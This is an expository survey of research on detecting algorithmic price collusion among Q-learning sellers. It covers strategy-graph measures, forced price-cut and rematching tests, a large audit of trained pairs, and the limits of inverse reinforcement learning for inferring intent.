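If the investigator can query frozen copies of both sellers' programs, and knows that they use only last period's prices, she can fill in both tables completely. Eschenbaum and Meylahn combine the two tables into what they call a *strategy graph*. Each point in the graph is a state, here a pair of last period's prices, and an arrow runs from it to the pair of prices that the two sellers will charge next. The arrows from any starting point eventually lead to a loop, which may be a single point. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this loop the *attractor*, and the states that lead to it are its basin.

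The graph describes the two sellers' rules together, so an authority that can query only one firm's program can't draw it. In the earlier example, one seller matched a rival that cut to M for a single period and then returned to H on its own. If both sellers use the matching rule, the same cut leaves them swapping prices forever, with one at H and the other at M.

In a simple competitive case, both sellers charge L whatever happened before, so all nine arrows lead to L, L, including the one from L, L to itself.

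In one of the collusive cases, both sellers charge H after either H, H or L, L, and charge L after any of the other seven states. If one seller cuts from H to M, both charge L in the next period and then return to H. On the profits given earlier, the seller that cuts gains about 0.07 in the first period and loses about 0.11 in the second, so the cut doesn't pay.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for numbers that distinguish graphs like these, and three of their measures turn out to be the most useful:

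- *Maximum betweenness*. For each state outside the attractor, count how many states pass through it on their way to the attractor, including the state itself. The measure is the highest count. It is 1 in the competitive case, where every state goes directly to L, L, and 8 in the collusive case, where all eight other states pass through L, L.
- *Attractor in-degree*. This is the number of arrows that end at the attractor, averaged over its states if it has several. It is 9 in the competitive case and 2 in the collusive one.
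- *Average path length*. This is the average number of steps to the attractor, counting 0 for the attractor itself. It is 8/9, or 0.89, in the competitive case and 15/9, or 1.67, in the collusive one.

None of these requires the investigator to know which prices the points represent, what the firms' costs are, or how much demand there is for their products. If a graph has several attractors, Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the part with the most states.

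### From 101 equilibria to 1,800 trained pairs

They first computed the measures for all 101 equilibria of the three-price game and grouped the equilibria by the prices at the main attractor. The table gives the average for each group, with the range in brackets.

| Prices at the main attractor | Number of equilibria | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
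| Both L | 28 | 1.00 (1–1) | 6.75 (5–9) | 0.85 (0.80–0.89) |
| Both M | 48 | 5.33 (3–8) | 4.33 (2–7) | 1.38 (1.1–1.7) |
| Both H | 25 | 7.52 (5–8) | 2.48 (2–5) | 1.96 (1.3–2.3) |

Maximum betweenness separates the first group from the other two without any overlap. Its correlation with the profit-based collusion index is 0.94.

Trained sellers may not be in equilibrium, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices. They used six discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95 because no pair ended up at competitive profits at the usual 0.95, which would have left no competitive pairs to compare with the collusive ones. The average collusion index rose from 0.20 for the least patient sellers to 0.65 for the most patient.

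Across all 1,800 pairs, the correlation with the index was +0.67 for maximum betweenness, −0.67 for attractor in-degree and +0.57 for average path length. A correlation of 0.67 in either direction means that a straight-line prediction from either of the first two measures would account for about 45% of the variation in the index. Either measure could help an authority choose which pairs to investigate, but it would often be wrong about a particular pair.

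Pooling six discount factors could produce a correlation merely because patient sellers differ from impatient ones in both respects. But among the 500 pairs trained at a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation was still +0.73 for maximum betweenness and −0.56 for attractor in-degree. It was weaker for path length, at +0.24. In the median graph for pairs at that discount factor with an index above 0.8, 223 of the 224 states outside a one-point attractor passed through a single state.

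Eschenbaum and Meylahn also tried a different learning method, Decentralized Q-learning, on 600 runs with five prices. The correlations were +0.66, −0.41 and +0.55. In another test, they added 500 pairs made by matching sellers that had trained separately. These pairs mostly set prices close to the competitive level. In the combined sample of 1,000, the correlations for maximum betweenness and attractor in-degree remained strong, at +0.69 and −0.60, while the correlation for path length fell to +0.18.

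The newly matched pairs also show that the best measure, maximum betweenness, can mislead. Their prices were low, yet an average of 89 states passed through the busiest point in their graphs. Within this group, maximum betweenness had almost no correlation with the index (+0.06). Sellers apparently keep much of the structure they acquired with a former partner even when it no longer supports high prices.

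*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) gives further reason to doubt path length. It draws the same kind of graph for sellers with four prices. The paths back to the steady state are shorter in one run with high prices than in one with low prices, the opposite of what Eschenbaum and Meylahn predict. A handful of runs can't establish whether path length is reliable, but an authority would do better to rely on the other two measures.

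No measure has a threshold that applies in every market. A comparison with rules filled in at random would at least show how much structure arises by chance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made this comparison for the largest basin, which held 77.5% of the states on average for random tables and 99.3% for trained ones. A basin that covers most of the graph is therefore weak evidence of learning.

### What the measures miss

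Of the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn class as competitive, 27 contain a grim trigger, a collusive strategy that their measures don't detect. Suppose both sellers charge H after H, H and L after anything else. A market that starts at H, H stays there, because any cut would bring permanent low prices. In the graph, H, H is an isolated point with an arrow to itself, and the other eight states all lead directly to L, L. The measures use only this larger part of the graph, which looks the same as competition.

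Measuring the part of the graph with the highest prices instead doesn't solve the problem. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried this on the 101 equilibria, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell from 0.94 to 0.02. The states that show the punishment aren't connected to the high-price point, so this part of the graph contains no detour to measure.

They found that Q-learning rarely produces such rules. In 97.7% of their main runs, the prices the sellers reached belonged to the largest part of the graph. But a grim trigger takes only a line or two of code, and a firm that wanted to pass this kind of audit could write one by hand.

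Another approach considers price levels. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Price Traces*, classifies attractors by their prices and the size of their basins, and studies ways to remove the high-price ones. An anonymous disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar procedure. It scores each attractor by how far its average price exceeds the competitive benchmark, gives more weight to attractors with larger basins, and adds up the excess over a chosen threshold.

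The table shows both approaches applied to four simple cases in which the two sellers follow the same rule. The last column uses a basic version of the price-based score, with L counted as 0, H as 1 and the threshold at M.

| Rule that both sellers follow | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Price-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Always H | 1 | 9 | 0.50 |
| H after H, H or L, L; otherwise L | 8 | 2 | 0.50 |
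| H after H, H; otherwise L | 1 | 8 | 0.06 |

"Always L" and "always H" have identical graphs once the prices are removed, so the structural measures can't distinguish the lowest-priced possible market from the highest-priced. The price-based score separates them, but it gives the same result for sellers that react to each other and sellers that don't. It also gives the grim trigger a score near zero, even if the market has been in the high-price state for years, because the basin of that attractor contains only one of the nine states. An auditor should therefore check which state the market is in as well as where most of the arrows lead. The price-based score also needs estimates of the competitive and monopoly prices, which the structural measures were designed to avoid.

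Both approaches assume a finite number of states, each leading to exactly one next state. If demand varies at random, a state may lead to several others. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) handles this by including a demand signal in each state and looking for a group of states that play never leaves once it has entered. If prices can take any value, the states can't all be listed. For sellers controlled by neural networks, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) freezes the networks at the end of training and traces prices from a selection of starting points. In the run it shows, prices return to one of two resting points after a one-period departure. The traced paths are good evidence about the starting points tried, but prices that start in a small region between those points could behave differently.

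### When the whole table is known

Even if none of these difficulties arises and the investigator has every entry in both tables, a busy low-price state in the graph may not be punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* takes a central low-price state as proof that the programs have learned a reward-punishment scheme. Eschenbaum and Meylahn are more cautious, and say that such a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response in a state that the program rarely met in training. They add that a graph cannot identify agreement or intent.

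The rule in the third row of the table shows how this could happen. One programmer might write it to make price cuts unprofitable for the rival. Another might write it as a precaution against faulty data. She expects to see both prices at H, so if anything else appears, her program charges its lowest price for one period and then starts again at H. A Q-learning program might arrive at the same nine entries with no instruction about rivals or faulty data, and some of those entries might be left over from a few random trials early in training. All three programs would give the same answer to every query, and two copies of any of them would produce the same graph.

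## Does retaliation after a price cut show that an algorithm punishes its rival?

Most of the evidence that learned pricing programs punish price cuts comes from one experiment. Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in the standard market until they settled on high prices, then forced one seller to cut its price and recorded the other's response. Other researchers have reproduced the result and can look up every response in a frozen program's table, but they still disagree about whether those responses amount to punishment.

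### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 training sessions and tested the resulting pairs in three steps.

1. Freeze both sellers' rules and start from the prices on which they have settled.
2. For one period, override one seller's rule and make it charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's price.
3. Let the seller's own rule take over again, and record both prices until they settle.

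On average, the rival dropped its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually over five to seven periods. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. The seller that made the cut lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profits. Across all the sessions, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

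A seller might keep its price high because it has failed to discover that a cut would pay, or because a cut would not pay once the rival responded. Only the second is collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it, and they interpret the drop and return in prices after a forced cut as a reward-punishment scheme. They also point out that after small forced cuts, both sellers went below the forced price in the next period. They argue that a stable system returning mechanically to its resting point would be unlikely to "overshoot" in this way.

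That argument works for a system that moves smoothly, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. But prices in a learned table can jump from one row to the next, so the system can pass through any price, including a very low one, on its way back to the resting point.

### Equilibrium and rematching

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each seller's rule was a good response to its rival's. Holding the rival's rule fixed, they calculated the long-run payoff from each price in each state and compared the best price with the one the seller's rule gave. In about half of the sessions, both rules gave the best price in every state that occurs in normal play. The average shortfall in those states was 0.2% of the long-run payoff. Over all 225 states it was 1.8%, and the rules very rarely gave the best price in every state.

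Off-path failures matter because a rival that knew a seller would lose by carrying out a punishment might not take the threat seriously. Game theorists call a pair of rules *subgame perfect* when each is the best response to the other in every state, including those that never arise in normal play. Calvano and colleagues did not expect trial and error to meet such a demanding standard in a table of this size, but they concluded that even a clever opponent would have very little scope to exploit the trained sellers.

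They then paired settled sellers with new partners and let them keep learning, but without trying random prices. The profit-based collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the sellers adapted. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken, at somewhat lower profits. The sellers had evidently learned to coordinate with a particular partner, but something in their training, or simply the absence of random prices, made it quicker to coordinate with a new one.

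### Genuine and spurious collusion

High prices can also arise without sellers reacting to each other. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion *genuine* when the prospect of retaliation keeps programs from cutting their prices, and *spurious* when the programs are simply missing opportunities to earn more.

The study compared two ways of making a program explore. One is the random exploration used in the standard market. The other, optimistic initialization, starts every cell of the table at a value that is far too high. When the program tries a price, the value in the corresponding cell falls, and the program moves on to another price until the estimates match the payoffs.

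The sellers offered identical products at a cost of 1 per unit, and customers would pay up to 2. A seller with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, so collusion in the strict sense is impossible. Random exploration led such sellers to the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07, or at most one step higher. Optimistic initialization led them to much higher prices. The researchers then gave the sellers one period of memory but had them put almost all weight on current profit. Future retaliation could hardly deter these sellers, yet optimistic initialization again produced high prices and random exploration produced competitive ones.

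When the sellers explored at random, prices rose only when the sellers became more patient, and very patient sellers earned over 80% of monopoly profits. These pairs also retaliated when one seller was forced to cut its price, but the pairs whose high prices the researchers class as spurious did not.

These comparisons are good evidence that memory and patience contribute to the high prices. They are less direct evidence of punishment, because the discount factor also affects how Q-learning updates its table. In the standard market, the collusion index fell to 0.16 as the discount factor fell to 0.35, but rose slightly as the sellers became even less patient. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to the effect on learning. If the discount factor affects learning at these low values, it may also do so at higher ones, where the results agree with the theory of punishment.

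### Price rises provoke the same response

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) observed that aggressive price wars follow price rises as well as price cuts. This is odd if the price wars are meant to keep prices up. Suppose both sellers in the three-price game charge M, and one raises its price to H. Even if the other seller does not respond, the first seller's profit falls from 0.304 to 0.220 and the other's rises from 0.304 to 0.410, so the other seller has no reason to deter the rise.

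Calvano and colleagues replied in their 2023 paper that the collusion is still genuine, because grim triggers also respond to higher prices. A seller that charges M after both sellers charged M, and L after anything else, would respond to a rise to H by charging L. The same rule makes price cuts unprofitable, so the response to price rises is compatible with deterrence. But they too find it puzzling that programs would learn this response by trial and error.

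Epivent and Lambin also found that the programs sometimes settle on outcomes that are worse for the sellers than competition, and then penalize departures from those outcomes. The response seems to restore whatever prices the programs had settled on. It may keep high prices in place, but the high prices may not be the reason for it.

### The same pattern from other rules

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) points out that prices can also drop and return after one forced cut under rules that don't deter price cuts in general. In the three-price game, suppose both sellers charge L whenever one of them has just charged M and the other H, and charge H in every other case. They start at H, H. The standard test would force a cut to M, because that is the most profitable cut for a single period. The seller that cuts earns 0.410 in that period, both sellers charge L in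 the next, and then both return to H. The cut doesn't pay, and the graph of prices looks just like punishment.

But a seller that cut to L would meet no retaliation. It could charge L in every period while the other charged H, and earn 0.368 a period instead of 0.337. The test would not have detected this because it forced only one kind of cut. Calvano and colleagues did try every one-period cut available in their market and found that almost none were profitable. That addresses this example, but it doesn't rule out a profitable plan that lasts longer.

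With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could examine everything. Each seller has 16 possible rules, so there are 256 pairs of rules. Only three symmetric pairs can be equilibria at any discount factor or rate of random pricing:

- both sellers always charge L;
- both use a grim trigger;
- both charge H after H, H or L, L, and L otherwise. This rule is known as win-stay-lose-shift.

Den Boer and colleagues count win-stay-lose-shift and the grim trigger as collusive, with some doubt about the grim trigger because a single random low price ends the high prices for good. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% in grim triggers, and 3.6% in permanent low prices. The remaining 53% or so ended in pairs of rules that were not equilibria, though their prices could still be above the competitive level.

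These proportions come from a market with two prices and may not hold in one with 15. A pair's reactions may still deter price cuts even if its strategies are not an equilibrium. But the same training procedure can end in collusive equilibria in some runs and in something else in others, so an investigator cannot tell from the training method what a particular pair has learned.

Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that firms would get this far in practice. While the sellers still choose many prices at random, there is no collusive equilibrium for them to learn. In the two-price game, win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the share of random choices falls below about 29%, and both sellers must then happen to try H together often enough. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, they accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant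 to the firm's objective. This bears on how much regulators should worry, but it doesn't settle what the retaliation means once training is complete.

### When sellers meet strangers

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, argued that researchers had been testing pricing programs only against the partners they trained with. A firm would probably train its program offline and then deploy it against a competitor's program that it had not trained with. Their version of the standard market had 20 prices and a range of production costs. During training, the profit-based index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the costs.

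They then stopped the sellers' programs from learning and paired them with programs from separate runs that differed only in the random numbers used. Profits fell to the competitive level on average, and letting the programs play longer made no difference. When learning resumed, profits slowly returned to a fairly high level. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe this as overfitting, meaning that each program had learned a rule that suited one rival's behavior but did not work more widely. Even pairs that had settled on the same high prices retaliated differently over time after a price cut.

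A price collapse after rematching doesn't show that the sellers were not punishing each other, because one would expect the same collapse from punishing sellers with incompatible target prices. Consider two sellers that undoubtedly punish. One charges H if both sellers charged H in the previous period, and L otherwise. The other follows the same rule with M in place of H. Each rule sustains its own target price when both sellers use it. But when these two sellers are matched, each treats the other's target price as a departure, so both charge L forever.

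High prices that survive rematching would not prove punishment either. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, so it could not react to a rival, and high prices still survived rematching in some versions of the market.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran most of these tests, and some new ones, on the same set of frozen sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each, then began by repeating the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average from a starting level of 1.775. In 1,006 pairs, prices returned to their earlier levels, after 4.7 periods on average. The original finding clearly doesn't depend on one team's code.

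Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival's price dropped below its starting level, falling on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding on a large sample and rules out the idea that the programs respond specifically to undercutting. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, it can't rule out a trigger rule that responds to any departure.

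They then examined the return to high prices. In 914 pairs, all 225 states lead to the same final price pair or cycle. Prices in such a pair always come back after a cut, so the return is not evidence of why they fell. They also forced price cuts on 1,024 pairs of their randomly filled tables. Prices returned exactly to their starting point in 70.4% of these trials, taking 14.1 periods on average, compared with 99.2% and 5.1 periods for the trained pairs. Programs that have learned nothing therefore often return to their old prices too, but training makes the return faster and more reliable.

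This is the audit's most useful result, because it means that half of the pattern is no longer evidence for punishment. But a single resting point isn't evidence against punishment either. If both sellers use win-stay-lose-shift in the three-price game, for example, every state leads back to H, H, and price cuts are unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that prices returned from every state in 92% of their sessions. They had reason to expect this, because random prices keep disturbing the market during training, and a pair that never recovered from a disturbance would soon lose its high prices.

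### Opponents that really punish

Another test paired each of 2,048 trained sellers with a grim trigger, a program that the researchers wrote to keep a cooperative price until its rival undercut it and then to charge a low price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers had undercut the program and triggered the permanent low prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the trained sellers have no working model of their opponent.

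The result rules out the interpretation that the sellers have learned to recognise and respect a threat. It is less informative about whether they would punish a rival themselves. A frozen program cannot learn from its opponent, and it uses a price only to look up a row in its table. If the grim trigger's cooperative price differed from the price a seller had settled on with its partner, the seller began the test outside its usual pattern of prices, where even one with a working punishment rule would have cut its price.

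A comparison with the textbook best response has a similar weakness. The researchers compared how each seller's price varied with the rival's last price against the prices that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation was only 0.18, and individual sellers ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This is evidence that the sellers don't compute short-run best responses, but a seller can punish its rival without computing them. For example, a grim trigger strategy could charge the tenth-lowest of the 15 prices after the rival has charged it, and the lowest price after anything else. Its rank correlation with a steadily rising best-response curve would be about 0.12, lower than the average for the trained sellers.

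The researchers also wrote two punishing rules by hand in tables of the same size. When a rival charged the lowest price for five periods, a seller using one rule cut its price for exactly five periods, and a seller using the other cut it permanently. The table format therefore cannot explain why the learned rules look so disorderly by comparison. The test does not show whether Q-learning could ever find rules as tidy as the handwritten ones.

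Finally, they rematched the frozen sellers at random 2,000 times. The price-based index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price. Incompatible targets can't fully explain the drop, because the index still fell to 0.138 when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

However, the figure is an average over all 225 starting states. Two grim triggers with the same target would also score close to 0, since they hold high prices from only one starting state. The rematched sellers lacked a shared way to return to high prices from the other states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention of the pair, not a strategy that either seller has on its own. That fits the evidence well, but such a convention can still include punishment.

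### The most profitable deviation

The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from calculating how much a seller could earn if it knew its partner's entire table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the usual calculation for a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the seller gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later, after discounting.

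They then let the seller choose any plan, however long. If the partner always charges r(s) in state s, the best long-run payoff V from that state satisfies

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s)) ]

Here π is the seller's profit for the period, and the pair (p, r(s)) is the next state. There are only 225 states, so a computer can solve these equations exactly. The best plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's learned rule on average, with a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already earning as much as they could.

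A longer price cut can be profitable even if every one-period cut loses money. Suppose a seller in the three-price game matches its rival's last price, except that it returns to H after both have charged M. Its rival could keep charging H, cut to M once, or cut to M and stay there.

| Period | Rival's profit if it never cuts | If it cuts to M once | If it stays at M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.337 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
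| 2 | 0.337 | 0.220 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.410 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.304 |

As with the plain matching rule, a single cut to M doesn't pay, and a single cut to L earns even less. But a rival that stays at M earns 0.357 a period on average, about 6% more than if it had never cut. The forced-cut test would therefore indicate successful deterrence even though a rival could profit from a lasting cut.

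A gain of 17.5% can be consistent with the shortfall of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported if the two figures come from different tests. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier check as testing whether a seller could gain by changing one price in normal play and then going back to its own rule. Such a check would miss plans in which the seller leaves the normal path and stays away from it.

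The 1.8% shortfall over all states is the more relevant figure, because a longer plan passes through those states. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all future periods add up to 20, so a plan that gained 1.8% of the long-run payoff at every step would gain 36% in total. A gain of 17.5% is well below that and therefore consistent with the earlier figures, and the claim that a clever opponent could hardly exploit these sellers was too strong.

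### How much the 17.5% proves

Computing the best plan requires the partner's complete table, which a competitor would rarely have. It also assumes that the partner never changes. If the partner's program kept learning, it would lose money to the plan and revise the relevant cells, perhaps before the plan had earned much. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that no learning program solves these equations, and they use the result to measure the gap. They conclude that deterrence is incomplete, since it works against the one-period cut but not against the best available plan.

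The size of the gap for fully trained sellers is also uncertain. The main sample trained for a fixed two million periods, with prices reset to a random state every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained without resets until the rules were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed that procedure, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, and single cuts still didn't pay in any of the five retrained pairs. These results show that the gap doesn't always disappear with longer training, but five pairs are too few to establish its usual size or how often it would be close to zero.

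All of this evidence also concerns programs that store a table. A seller controlled by a neural network generalises from one price to similar ones, so its responses might be smoother and transfer more easily to a new partner. The tests using a forced price rise, rematching and scripted opponents would still work on such a program, but the argument that prices must eventually repeat would not apply, because it depends on a finite list of states.

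Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that high prices survive because deviation is never tried, rather than because it would be unprofitable. This is persuasive for long plans. Q-learning explores by choosing isolated random prices, so it will seldom find a profitable sequence of several cuts, especially late in training, when random prices are rare. The argument is less persuasive for single cuts. As random pricing becomes rarer, a pair of sellers repeatedly returns to its usual prices, and from there each seller has probably tried most of the available cuts many times. If those cuts lost money because the rival reacted, the losses lowered the values recorded for them in the Q-table and helped keep the price high.

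### The case for still calling it collusion

On this account, the rival's reaction has some of the effects that punishment has in economic theory. A seller that makes a single price cut earns less because of how the other seller responds. Programs that can't remember past prices, or that give no weight to future profit, charge close to the competitive price when they explore at random. Calvano and colleagues also found that harsher responses went with higher profits across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a seller with a higher price has further to drop. Even so, the findings together make it unlikely that the reactions are irrelevant to the prices.

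Requiring that no plan could beat the scheme also seems too strict. A human cartel is still a cartel even if one member could have cheated more cleverly. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* even treats exploitability as a sign of collusion. The method keeps the rivals' rules fixed and retrains one program against them. If the rivals' rules are competitive, retraining yields no gain, but if they are collusive, the program can learn a complex deviation that exploits them. On this test, the profitable plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso count against deterrence would count as evidence of collusion. But a seller that charged H in every period would also be exploitable, even though it punishes no one.

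Whether the trained pairs collude therefore depends partly on the standard. About nine pairs in ten qualify if collusion requires that the rival's reaction make a single price cut unprofitable, but only one of the 1,024 pairs in the main sample qualifies if neither seller could gain from any other plan. Calvano and colleagues take their definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, who describes a reward-punishment scheme as "designed to provide the incentives" for high prices. The experiments measure the incentives that a pair of tables creates, but they don't test whether anything in the programs or their training justifies calling the scheme "designed".

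## Can a purpose or an intention be read off behaviour?

If a shopkeeper lowers her price every morning to match the shop across the road, her neighbours conclude that she wants to keep her customers. Computer scientists have tried to turn this kind of inference into a procedure. Reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning start with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and search for behaviour that earns a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it.

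Engineers use the method to build machines that imitate skilled people. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for this use, the inferred objective needn't be the person's real one, as long as it helps the machine imitate them. But an investigator who wants to know why a seller matches its rival's prices needs to find the seller's actual objective.

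### Three explanations of the matching rule

An objective does nothing until something turns it into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call that something a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any policy, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three (p, R) pairs that fit it perfectly. Here they are for the matching rule.

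| Seller | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the price with the highest reward | 1 for matching the rival's last price, 0 for any other price |
| Anti-rational | Picks the price with the lowest reward | −1 for matching the rival's last price, 0 for any other price |
| Habitual | Matches, whatever the rewards are | 0 for every price |

All three sellers fill in the table's nine entries identically. The rational seller wants to match and does, the anti-rational seller wants to avoid matching and fails every time, and the habitual seller doesn't want anything.

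Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and the environment, so more observation won't separate the competing explanations. They also show that *every* reward function fits every policy, since a planner that ignores its reward can be paired with any reward. And any believable explanation has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. If a seller who wants profit and plans ahead would match its rival's prices, so would a seller who wants losses and always picks the price it expects to serve that aim worst.

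Armstrong and Mindermann give a natural example of one action that could have either of two opposite motives. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that watching Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, would usually reveal her motive, but they say that people who draw such conclusions are already assuming a great deal about how others think.

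### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, and an anti-rational seller seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
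2. Anyone who has the policy can write down each of the three pairs in the table with very little extra code.
3. The three pairs are therefore always close to being the simplest that fit.

The true pair is probably not that simple, because a realistic account of a person has to include what she wants and exactly how she falls short of getting it. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these make the program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but present it as a conjecture. The mirror image of the true pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't rule it out either.

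The matching rule, "copy the rival's last price", takes one line of code, while a pair that includes a profit formula, a forecast of the rival's reactions and a discount factor takes many more. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the explanation that the seller acts from habit. This is correct if the seller really is a one-line program, but it would be wrong for a manager who had thought carefully about her rival's reactions and arrived at the same nine entries.

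Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the program's running time as well as its length, and find that the three simple pairs of planner and reward still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but would let in others that are no more believable.

*Normative assumptions* would help. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because otherwise people wouldn't agree so often about each other's motives. For a pricing system, an investigator might assume that sellers prefer profits to losses and don't systematically choose their worst option. These assumptions are reasonable, and they rule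 out the anti-rational seller and the mirror image. But they don't show whether the seller matches prices out of habit or according to a plan, or how the plan is meant to raise profit.

### If the investigator knows how the seller plans

Suppose the investigator does know the planner, for instance that the seller always finds the best long-run plan for its objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows how much about the reward would remain unknown even with unlimited data.

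Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to state s, and let δ be the discount factor. If a seller moves from state s to state s′ by charging p, replace its reward R with

R′(s, p, s′) = R(s, p, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, known as *potential shaping*, never alters which plans are best. For example, let Φ be 1 when both sellers have just charged H and 0 otherwise, with δ = 0.95. The seller now gains an extra 0.95 for entering the high-price state, loses 0.05 for each period it stays there, and loses 1 for leaving. Starting from that state, its total discounted loss is 1 whether it stays forever (0.05 × 20), leaves at once, or leaves and comes back. Because the total is the same whatever the seller does, it doesn't affect the seller's choice. An investigator who inferred R′ might think she had found a bonus for collusion, even though the seller would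 behave identically if it were maximising only R.

Other ambiguities matter more. Skalse and colleagues show that if the investigator sees only what an optimal seller does in normal play, the reward in situations that never come up is almost unconstrained. It only has to be low enough that the seller would not gain by bringing those situations about. Two sellers at H might have very different rewards for a price war and still set the same prices, as long as neither would gain by starting one.

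A reward that fits every observed choice may still predict badly in a new market. Suppose that after a certain price the rival responds with H half the time and L half the time, and the seller values the result at 0.3 on average. The value could be 0.3 in both cases, or 10 after H and −9.4 after L. If a new rival always responds with H, the first reward function values the result at 0.3 and the second at 10, so their predictions differ greatly. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the environment's responses have changed, the inferred reward can be wrong in any way. The result assumes that the reward may depend on what happens next, as profit may depend on the rival's next price.

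### Watching the seller in other markets

The obvious remedy is to observe the same seller in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyses how much this helps when the agent behaves optimally in each one.

Suppose a seller charges L whenever its rival does. Its aim may be profit, since L is the most profitable reply to L for a single period, or it may be to sell as many units as possible. An investigator could test this by raising the seller's cost from 1 to 1.30 per unit. Under the standard demand formula, L would then earn 0.082 a period against a rival at L, while M would earn 0.106. The seller would switch to M if its aim were profit for the period, but stay at L if its aim were to maximise sales.

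Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn much more about what an agent values. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between that state for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. She adjusts the odds to find the point at which the agent switches. The probability of the best state at that point is the value of the state being tested, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

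Two kinds of ambiguity remain after every such experiment. Behaviour can't reveal the units of the reward or any constant added to it, because neither affects what the agent does. An agent that values everything equally may behave in any way, so no experiment can exclude indifference. A reward of 0 therefore fits the habitual seller's behaviour however many markets the investigator tries. Amin and Singh attach rewards only to states. If rewards may also depend on moves between states, experiments can't rule out potential shaping either, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

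Real investigators have much less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares and had to work out how much an agent valued each square. The highest reward was 10. With only one maze, even the best of 1,300 variants of the usual approach misjudged some square by more than 5 on average.

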